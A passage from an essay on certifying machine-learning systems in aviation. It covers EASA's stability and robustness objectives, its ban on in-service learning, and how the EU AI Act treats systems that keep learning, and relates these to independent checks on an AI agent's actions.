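Aviation regulators already distinguish between a dependable training process and a dependable model. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) does so in its second concept paper on machine learning, published in 2024. Objective LM-11 calls for an analysis of how stable the *learning algorithm* is under disturbances during development, such as replaced data points, labelling errors and different random starting values. Objective LM-12 calls for verification that the *trained model* is stable under disturbances in operation, such as sensor noise, across all the conditions it is designed for, including edge cases.

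LM-11 is closer to the subject of a convergence theorem, but an algorithm could satisfy such a theorem and still fail LM-11. Its training runs can converge every time and still produce a different model after a small change in the data, just as the urn's early draws led to different limits. An algorithm could also pass LM-11 by producing nearly the same unsafe model every time, which is why LM-12 and the objectives after it apply to the model itself.

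LM-13 adds tests in adverse conditions, with inputs outside the intended range and inputs designed to cause errors. EASA considers formal methods promising for this, but says they appear limited to local evaluations in current research. A developer must also repeat the stability and robustness checks on the version that runs on the target hardware, since converting a model can change its behaviour. The safety assessment of the whole system uses the results of the performance tests.

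Even with all this evidence, EASA will initially exclude supervised learning from items at the two most demanding assurance levels for aircraft. It will accept unsupervised learning, where the data have no labels, only in items at a much lower level.

EASA's guidance assumes that a model's weights stay fixed after training. Its later rulemaking proposal, from November 2025, would prohibit learning during operations in certified environments, as EASA explains in Halldale's article *Navigating the Runway*. Developers would train new versions offline and introduce them through a controlled, documented process, while operators monitor performance in service. This removes most of the difficulty of guaranteeing a component that keeps changing, though its surroundings can still change.

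EASA (2026) has since released a proposed third issue of the concept paper for consultation, which extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and to advanced automation with no person present during the operation. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities that September, EASA (2026) suggested that authorities ask applicants about a system's intended function, its operating limits, and its behaviour in normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions. It also suggested asking how operators will detect misuse, changes in the data and declining performance.

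According to the conference paper, an AI tool may need no qualification of its own if an independent check fully verifies all of its output. If people rely on the output without such a check, the tool needs qualification in proportion to the risk. The permission gate and proof-carrying contracts follow the same logic, since a sound check on every action makes a guarantee about the agent's learning unnecessary.

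EASA wrote its rulemaking proposal in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The Act is more permissive than the proposal about learning after sale. If a high-risk system continues to learn, Article 15 requires its developers to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops in which biased outputs influence later inputs. Under Article 43, a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, the procedure that checks a system against the Act. Changes don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and documented them at the first assessment.

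A developer could use this exemption for a threshold that moves only within a stated range, but would need evidence that the gate is safe at every value in that range and while the threshold is moving.
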